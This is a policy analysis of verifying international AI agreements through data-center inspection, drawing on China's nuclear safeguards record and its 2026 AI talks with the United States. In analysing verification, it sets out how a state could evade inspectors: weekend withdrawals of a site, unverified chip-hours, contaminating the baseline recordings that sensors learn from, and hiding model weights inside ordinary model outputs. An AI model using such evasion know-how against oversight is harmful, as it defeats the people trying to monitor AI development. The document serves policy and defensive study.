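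Since late 2024, researchers have published several detailed plans for verifying AI agreements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a regime modeled on the IAEA that combines chip tracking, tamper-resistant reporting by the chips and audits of data centers. Most of the plans assume binding rules that cover every large data center. A voluntary offer would be much weaker, but inspectors at a selected site could use the same methods.

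### Listing and selecting data centers

The 1988 agreement lets China choose which facilities to list and does not define "peaceful". Both would cause more trouble with data centers than with nuclear plants. A nuclear plant sits on one fenced site, but chips in different cities can train one AI model together over network links. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) plan for the possibility that splitting training this way will reduce efficiency only slightly. An entry on the list would therefore have to describe a site's outside connections as well as its buildings.

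A data center can also switch from civilian to military use within a day, because the same chips can run a bank's customer service chatbot and analyze military satellite images. A state could promise to list only sites without military customers, but inspectors would need customer records to check this. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from advanced military hardware, which would make later inspections less sensitive.

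Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would confine inspections to the largest clusters of chips and design them to protect trade secrets. That would keep the number of sites manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.)

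Chip exports could add data centers to the list of sites offered for inspection, much as nuclear imports add facilities to China's list. An exporting government could approve a sale on condition that the buyer's state offers the data center for inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as an established but invasive way to check where exported chips are, and argues that export checks could test methods for later AI agreements.

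A new inspectorate would learn most at a site that does both training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs a finished model for users, because telling the two apart is one of the main technical problems. But under the 1988 terms, the inspectorate could select only from sites the state had listed, and the state could choose to list only sites that do inference.

### What inspectors would count

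Nuclear accountancy works because uranium stays where it is until somebody moves it or uses it up. Of the things inspectors could count in a data center, only the chips are like uranium in this way.

| Unit | What a visit could establish | What would need records or hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Their number, type, serial numbers and location | Whether any left between visits |
| Computing time | The most the site could have supplied | How much the operator used, for whom and for what |
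| Training runs | Very little | Which models the chips trained, and with how much computing |

**Chips**, like reactor fuel assemblies, are separate items with serial numbers, so the records should match a physical count exactly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors given access could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. Scher and Thiergart work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Because chips differ in computing power, the accounts would convert them to H100-equivalents, much as nuclear accounts convert uranium and plutonium to effective kilograms.

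Inspectors would not have to check every chip. Suppose a site should hold 80,000 chips and 800 are missing. A random check of 300 serial numbers would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. But if only 16 were missing, inspectors would have to check about 14,000 serial numbers to have the same chance.

**Computing time** is closer to what an AI agreement would want to limit. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. The sum resembles the one for nuclear material:

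computing unaccounted for = (chips × hours) − chip-hours of declared work that inspectors have confirmed

Over 30 days, 80,000 chips supply 57.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm 54.7 million, 2.9 million remain unaccounted for. Idle time and repairs might explain the difference, just as measurement error might explain a small gap at a plant that handles uranium powder. But inspectors cannot measure an hour of computing after it has passed, so they must rely on records made at the time by the operator or their own instruments.

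Most proposed rules apply to **training runs**, and they usually limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A draft treaty from MIRI would ban training above 10²⁴ operations (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). A finished training run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which the operator can copy, delete or send abroad.

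Inspectors could check a declared run by repeating part of it. The operator would supply the code, data and intermediate results, and the inspectors would see whether they got the same answer. Yonadav Shavit proposed checks of this kind in 2023. Companies would not want to hand over these secrets, so Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data center that both sides build and guard. The operator would also have to give inspectors a "hash" of the data when the work first ran. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It would no longer match if someone changed the file, but it does not reveal the contents.

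### What inspectors could check

A nuclear facility operator would struggle to hide a missing tonne of uranium in the week before a routine inspection, but a data center operator could stop a forbidden computation in minutes. Even a surprise visit would show little about what the data center had computed in the previous month. Inspectors would therefore depend on instruments that ran all the time, and would visit mainly to count chips and check that nobody had tampered with the instruments.

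*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, separates checking declared work from searching for undeclared work. It describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices on the network cables, sensors for signals such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors could start interviews with little preparation, though a loyal employee might lie. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

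*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every network cable into and out of a data center. The device would compute hashes of the traffic and send only those to the inspectors, while the operator kept the original data. The inspectors could later pick records at random for a secure facility to examine. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record.

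Inspectors at an enrichment plant can likewise weigh the cylinders at the door without seeing the centrifuges. But data is easier to smuggle than uranium. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a large model in under three days by hiding the data in its AI models' ordinary answers. Nobody has yet built the complete device.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the chip while it was idle and while it ran a small model for users. Kimpson then used these recordings to build a program that flags anything different. The program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, although the recordings used to build it included no training.

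It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 80,000 sensors would raise about 9,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but inspectors would clearly need a much lower rate. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which calls for an investigation but does not prove a violation.

A more serious weakness is that the program could miss hidden training when Kimpson mixed some training into the recordings of permitted work. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and later run known training on the chips to test whether the program still worked.

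*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much computing could be hidden from a meter that measures total power. With the meter alone, the hidden computing could in the worst case reach 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, so the meter might rule out nothing. The figure can exceed one because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. With several further restrictions, including the right to re-run declared work, the limit fell to 5.9 percent. A power meter is therefore useful mainly alongside good records.

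Counters inside chips could record the chips' operations, and Nvidia's H100 already has such counters. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. Better counters would take years to develop, and it would take more years for chips with them to make up most of the stock.

The table gives the main estimates of how soon each method could be ready.

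| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Possible immediately, given access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Usable now, but each covers only one company (Ansari) |
| Whistleblower programs | Ready, with unclear effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) |
| Demonstration of the network device | A small team of engineers for a few months (Cankaya and colleagues) |
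| Devices outside the chips, installed in data centers | Perhaps as little as several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
| New counters inside chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread (Ansari) |
| Full checks on rules for data center computing | Not possible now, possible after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

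The shortest estimates are for building a device. Making it withstand a government that wants to defeat it could take much longer. The evidence so far comes from small experiments. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, while the largest training runs use many thousands.

Costs are also uncertain. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) roughly estimates that inspecting advanced AI chips would cost about as much as IAEA verification, or less. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to the chips. If that meant one inspector on site around the clock, a single data center would require about 1,100 inspector-days a year. Eight such sites would require more inspector-days than the IAEA used worldwide in 1986. Reliable instruments would make inspection much cheaper.

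### Withdrawal

A state could withdraw chips by removing them from a data center, or withdraw the whole data center by taking it off the list. It could also leave the chips in place and suspend inspection for a few days. The 1988 agreement sets no minimum notice period for withdrawals. The lack of one matters little when a state removes uranium, because inspectors can measure what is left. At a data center, the state could do a large amount of computing during a short withdrawal, then put the site back on the list with every chip still there.

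An agreement for data centers would therefore need a minimum notice period, and perhaps a limit on how often a site could leave inspection and return. The inspectorate could also publish the dates of each withdrawal. A state could still use the site as it liked while inspection was suspended, but other governments would know when that was.

Models are harder to account for than chips. Withdrawing 5 tonnes of uranium from a plant reduces its stock by 5 tonnes, but copying a model to an uninspected site leaves the original in place and the inspectors' count unchanged. Engineers at the other site could then train the copy further for military use.

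### A worked example

Take a state with ten large data centers that offers four of them. The inspectorate selects one. The example rests on these assumptions:

- The state has computing power equal to 1 million H100s. That is close to the 1.12 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China.
- Each large data center holds 80,000 of these chips, and smaller sites hold the other 200,000.
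- Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training achieves 40 percent of that.
- At the selected site, inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 95 percent of their chip-hours.

The last assumption is generous, since it is slightly better than the best case that Kimpson and colleagues calculated for power meters.

| | H100-equivalents | Share of the state's computing |
|---|---|---|
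| Whole state | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Ten large data centers | 800,000 | 80% |
| Four offered | 320,000 | 32% |
| One selected | 80,000 | 8% |
| Computing confirmed at the selected site | equal to 76,000 | 7.6% |

The state can truthfully announce that it has offered 40 percent of its large data centers while inspectors verify less than 8 percent of its computing. The verified share could easily be lower. It would be at most 2 percent if the state offered the four smallest of its large data centers and the one selected for inspection held 20,000 chips.

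The state could do a great deal of training at the other nine data centers. One of them can perform 80,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which gives these times:

| Size of training run | One unselected data center | Nine working together |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty | 8.7 hours | 1 hour |
| 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold | 3.6 days | 10 hours |
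| 10²⁷ operations, the limit in two other proposals | About a year | 40 days |

The last column assumes that the nine sites lose no efficiency by working together, so the real times would be somewhat longer.

The state could withdraw the selected data center at eight on a Friday evening and return it at eight on Monday morning. In those 60 hours the site could perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for several training runs above MIRI's limit. The inspectors would find all 80,000 chips on Monday, and their annual finding would still be true if it made the IAEA's usual exception for permitted withdrawals.

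Even without a withdrawal, inspectors could not confirm 5 percent of the computing at the selected site, which is 2.9 million chip-hours a month, or about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is four times MIRI's limit, though small compared with the rest of the state's computing.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails and where it holds

Inspectors would have much less warning at a large data center than at a fast reactor, because the data center could exceed MIRI's limit overnight, while plutonium builds up in the reactor's blanket over months.

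A customer in one country can also use rented chips in another remotely, so the state that hosts a data center may not be the one that benefits from it. A state could do its most sensitive training in rented data centers abroad, where an inspection at home would not find it. Cloud companies could help with both problems by pooling their billing records.

Physics sets roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but better methods keep reducing the computing that an AI model needs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would then take about 4 × 10²² in three years. A group of 800 missing chips could train it in about 32 hours, compared with 36 days now. An agreement would therefore have to keep lowering its thresholds and inspect smaller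 and smaller sites.

The comparison is closer for the chips, which are physical, expensive and hard to make. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, that only three firms make the high-speed memory they use, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential type of manufacturing machine. Inspectors could record chips as they left the factory, much as nuclear accounting starts when uranium is pure enough to use.

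Large data centers are also hard to hide. At 10 megawatts, a site needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program identified every data center above that size but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. A group of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container, which has no distinctive features from above. Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips may be untraceable to an owner through public information. That would be as many as the state in the example has in total, though one owner is unlikely to hold them all.

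Factory records and satellites could give other governments a fair idea of how much computing a state has. A voluntary offer would add little to that estimate, since the state would already have declared the sites it offered.

### Would a weak start help?

A voluntary offer could give researchers a large working data center to test their methods in, which they now lack. They need to know how often sensors raise false alarms across thousands of chips and how much the instruments slow the work. Kimpson's method also depends on honest recordings of permitted work. An operator that had volunteered would have little reason to falsify them, since its state could withdraw the site instead. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs of this kind.

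The nuclear record offers some support. The IAEA developed new methods through its inspections in China. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not complete its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, so a slow start need not mean failure.

Inspecting an honest volunteer would not show whether the methods can catch a cheat. To test that, the inspectors and the host could agree to have a separate team try to hide training from the inspectors. Voluntary inspection is also unlikely to grow through habit, since the IAEA's inspection effort in the nuclear-weapon states more than halved between 1986 and 2019.

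Scher, Abecassis and colleagues object that voluntary submission of chips "can likely not provide the assurance needed". They expect some states to refuse to take part, and they expect China and the United States to each assume the other is hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that any system that cannot find hidden sites would cover only the computing that states chose to show.

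These objections are decisive against a program meant to enforce a limit on AI training. In the worked example, the state could break any of the proposed limits without using the selected site. The objections are much weaker against a program meant to test instruments and train inspectors, which can work even if the state is hiding something elsewhere.

Governments could start with a test program and then describe it as proof of restraint. The inspectorate could make this harder by publishing, with each annual finding, its estimate of the share of the state's computing that the finding covered. In the example, inspectors would report that they had found no undeclared training at one data center with 8 percent of the state's chips and had no information about the other 92 percent.

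## China's stated positions on verification and on AI

China supports international verification in principle, but it wants a specific treaty to define the checks and states to decide for themselves what else they disclose. Its leaders have called for human control of AI and joint work on its risks. In September 2026 they agreed with the United States to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese announcement of that agreement does not mention inspecting data centers or AI models. Neither do President Xi Jinping's remarks in the official Chinese account of the next summit, in November.

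### Transparency and verification

In its April 2026 report on the NPT, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs treats transparency and verification separately. It wants the nuclear-weapon states to become more transparent "on an incremental and voluntary basis", in light of their own security and national conditions. It argues that these states cannot all safely disclose the same things because their forces differ in size and they face different threats. It calls China's unconditional promise never to use nuclear weapons first "the most practical measure of transparency", although outsiders cannot verify a promise about future conduct.

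In March 2026 China took ambassadors and other envoys from nearly 20 countries to the 816 nuclear facility in Chongqing, where it had stopped construction when the work was 85 percent finished. The ministry presents the visit as evidence of restraint. The visit also shows the limits of voluntary transparency, since China chose the site and showed the visitors a plant it no longer uses.

The ministry writes that verification measures "should not be developed away from the specific treaties" and that states should not pursue a single template for all treaties. This passage concerns nuclear disarmament, in which inspectors might have to examine warheads, so applying it to civilian computing is an inference. The argument has some merit, because states cannot design good checks until they know what they have promised. But it also suits China, which has accepted no treaty limits on the size of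 its nuclear arsenal. China considers it unfair to be asked to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia while its forces are "nowhere near" theirs.

China is more willing to endorse inspection in other fields. It supports a verifiable treaty to ban the production of nuclear material for weapons. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's State Council Information Office also calls for a legally binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with "an effective verification mechanism". Neither agreement exists yet, so these positions have not required China to admit inspectors.

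The treaty banning nuclear tests is stronger evidence. China undertook to build 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory for it, and by April 2026 it had finished all but one station. Six of the stations had been certified. AI inspection would probably depend on continuously running instruments, and these stations show that China will host such instruments under a treaty. However, they belong to a worldwide network that detects signs of nuclear explosions, and they do not monitor activity inside a particular Chinese plant.

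Given these positions, China could object if a group of governments proposed an inspectorate with the right to visit any data center above 10 megawatts without first agreeing on a limit for it to enforce. It could say that the visits were compulsory, were not based on a treaty and followed the same rules in every country. China would have less reason to object to a treaty that capped the size of training runs and contained its own inspection rules.

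A voluntary offer to open data centers to inspection would suit China's view of transparency, but inspectors would still need a promise from China that they could check. In the 1988 nuclear agreement, China made a narrow promise not to remove nuclear material from selected facilities without notice. It could make a similar promise about chips in selected data centers.

### The dispute over the AUKUS submarines

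China takes a stricter position on safeguards for other countries' submarines. Under the AUKUS partnership, the United States and Britain plan to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Australia is a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it would need to use its safeguards agreement's exception for naval reactors.

China objects that the submarines would bring large quantities of weapons-grade uranium to a non-nuclear-weapon state, and that existing safeguards could not ensure that none of it went into weapons. The State Council Information Office wants all IAEA members to discuss the arrangements and decide on them by consensus. The foreign ministry goes further, proposing a special committee open to all and asking the three countries to stop their cooperation until every state agrees. It also says the IAEA's staff should not consult the three countries about safeguards in the meantime.

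The case for involving other members is reasonable. The white paper describes this as the first transfer of naval reactors and weapons-grade uranium from nuclear-weapon states to a non-nuclear-weapon state, so the terms could set a precedent for later buyers. But a consensus rule would give every member, including China, a veto, and the standard text leaves the arrangements to the IAEA and the state concerned. China negotiated its own 1988 agreement directly with the IAEA.

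China also responds differently to similar submarine plans. It "firmly" opposes AUKUS, but only hopes that South Korea and the United States will "practice prudence" over the cooperation they announced in November 2025. The type of fuel might justify some of the difference, but China's relations with the countries involved probably matter too.

An AI agreement could run into the same dispute. China would probably want all members to approve any exemption from inspection for data centers that serve the armed forces of American allies. It would probably also object to rules that the United States and its partners wrote before inviting others to join.

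### China's program for AI governance

Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan includes testing AI systems for risks, sharing information about threats, setting technical standards, and helping developing countries.

Xi announced the organization's creation in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement. According to People's Daily's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), he promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centers run with regional bodies such as the African Union, and a weather warning system for 30 countries on the same occasion. He also called for closer alignment of governance rules and technical standards, which any inspectorate would need.

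The account does not mention an inspection role for the new organization, whereas the IAEA's statute gave it one from the start. The Chinese organization could take on such a role later, but its members would have to agree to be inspected.

In the same speech, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above others'. Chinese officials make a similar complaint about nuclear trade. The foreign ministry writes that governments should not use non-proliferation as a "decoupling" tool, by which it means cutting China and other countries off from technology through export controls and sanctions. Since 2021 China has promoted a UN General Assembly resolution on access to technology for peaceful uses, which the Assembly adopted again in 2024.

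China has also made commitments about military AI. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify this, and inspecting data centers would not provide one, because counting the chips in a building does not show whether an officer or a program can order a launch.

### Talks with the United States in 2026

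President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when Trump visited China in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that trade negotiators were now coordinating the talks, whereas an earlier round had been handled through diplomacy and scientific exchange. The analysis predicted that the new talks would focus on export controls and the governance of AI models.

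Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the United States initially kept chip export controls off the agenda. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within the trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

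In Washington that week, Xi told Trump that the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments then announced the incident channel and a further round of dialogue for November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

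The talks came closest to verification in November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. Such an exchange would show each government how the other tests its models, but not whether a particular company had run the tests or reported the results honestly.

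Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI "always under human control" (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). The next day, Bessent described a more specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

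The table shows how little data center inspection would help to check what the two countries have discussed so far.

| Subject | What data center inspectors could check |
|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Nothing directly, since the promise concerns military command |
| An incident channel (September 2026) | Perhaps whether a site's records showed an incident that its government had not reported |
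| Exchange of testing practices (expected by Bessent in November 2026) | Whether a company had run the tests it described, if it opened its records |
| Human involvement in major military operations (November 2026, according to Bessent) | Nothing directly |

A limit on training would give inspectors much more to do, but the accounts of these talks do not describe one.

### What would shape China's answer

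China's complaint about "decoupling" would apply most directly to chip export controls. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license.

The United States could offer better chips in return for inspection. But Bessent also reported a "paucity of orders" for the H200, because China is trying to build its own chips. If China does not want the chips on offer, it will not accept inspectors to get them. A chip better than the H200 might change that, but selling it would undercut the purpose of the controls.

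The export controls also make a simple chip count more sensitive. A list of serial numbers would show how many American chips China had, and might help American officials trace how restricted chips got there. A count of Chinese chips would show how fast China was replacing imports. The 1988 agreement forbids the IAEA to pass such details to other governments. An AI inspectorate could adopt the same rule, though China would still have to trust the inspectors to follow it.

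Fear of espionage could keep inspectors out of either country. Spying allegations connected with Nvidia were in the news when Trump and Xi met in November, although Bessent said the allegations did not come up. Neither American nor Chinese companies would want the other country's inspectors near their unreleased models. Each government could reduce the risk by rejecting individual inspectors, as China can under the 1988 agreement, or by insisting on staff from third countries. Instruments that report only short codes calculated from the data would reduce it further.

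**Military use** is a harder problem because a civilian data center can do military work with the same equipment. Scher and Thiergart, like Harack and colleagues, recommend keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military sites. That would protect secrets at a neighboring radar station or laboratory, but not those of a military program running on the civilian chips. Scher and colleagues mention that some agreements might treat AI data centers as military facilities because of the threat they could pose. China could then withhold the most important sites from inspection on the same grounds it gives for protecting nuclear secrets.

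Governments may also worry about what an enemy would do with a list of declared sites. China has condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards, arguing that the attacks undermined the whole non-proliferation system. Those attacks showed that accepting inspection does not protect a site in a conflict. Large data centers are easy to find, so a list of locations would add little, but inspectors' records of what each site did could help an attacker choose targets.

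**Data security law** would affect daily inspection work. China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether an international inspectorate would count as such a body. Either way, a cloud company would be unlikely to hand over customer records without asking the authorities.

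The law would not stop a government that had decided to accept inspection, since the government could approve transfers itself or change the rules. But if each transfer needed separate approval, officials could delay a visit without formally refusing it. An agreement could avoid this by listing in advance the records inspectors may see, and letting them study the most sensitive ones on site, as the 1988 agreement does for drawings of nuclear plants.

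China would also ask whether American data centers would be open to inspection on equal terms. It accepted compulsory chemical inspections under a treaty that put the same duties on its competitors. An equal arrangement for AI looks unlikely under the current US administration. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, and Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead. If the United States keeps its own sites closed, China can cite that as its reason for refusing inspection and avoid having to defend secrecy itself.

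Even equal terms might not persuade China to accept inspections. In nuclear disarmament, China argues that the countries with the largest arsenals must act first, and it could argue that the country with the most computing power should act first on AI. But that argument would fit poorly with how Chinese officials describe their country. In May 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson called China and the United States the "two leading AI powers".

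### What experts expect

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield sees advantages in including all the main AI powers in an international AI agency with inspectors, but thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. Belfield's reasons are general antagonism between China and the United States, Chinese objections to chip export controls, and fear of Chinese espionage among the United States and its allies.

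Only the second obstacle is a specifically Chinese objection, so Belfield is predicting that others would exclude China as much as that China would refuse. Since he wrote in July 2025, the two presidents have met repeatedly and begun talks on AI, which weakens the first obstacle. The new chip restrictions and the spying allegations strengthen the other two. Belfield also suggests that access to chips could encourage countries to join the agency. That might work with American allies, but it would confirm China's suspicion that inspection is part of a system to exclude it.

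Belfield uses the IAEA as a model, but none of the three reasons is based on how China has treated the IAEA's inspectors. At least one fact from that history counts against the prediction. China joined the IAEA in 1984, while it still rejected the NPT and had no access to American reactors. Membership did not oblige China to accept inspection at home, and an AI agency could admit China on similar terms.

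The Chinese foreign ministry cites China's nuclear record, including the 30 facilities it has offered for safeguards and its early adoption of the Additional Protocol. This account is accurate, but it leaves out how few of those facilities the IAEA selects and that China's Protocol gives inspectors no access.

Commentators in China are more interested in American motives than in inspection. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and analysts argued before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. They also expected that further restrictions would make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. If they are right about self-sufficiency, the United States will find it harder over time to trade chips for inspections.

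Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In September 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined foreign colleagues in Venice in calling for research on verifying AI safety claims, including those made by states. Scientists who attend such meetings are likely to favor cooperation already, so their support is weak evidence of what the military or the security services would accept.

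Governments can also change their minds about inspection. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control agreements during the Cold War. Yet START I, which later cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, as Scher and colleagues note. By then the Soviet Union had found a treaty it wanted, one that also sent inspectors to American bases.
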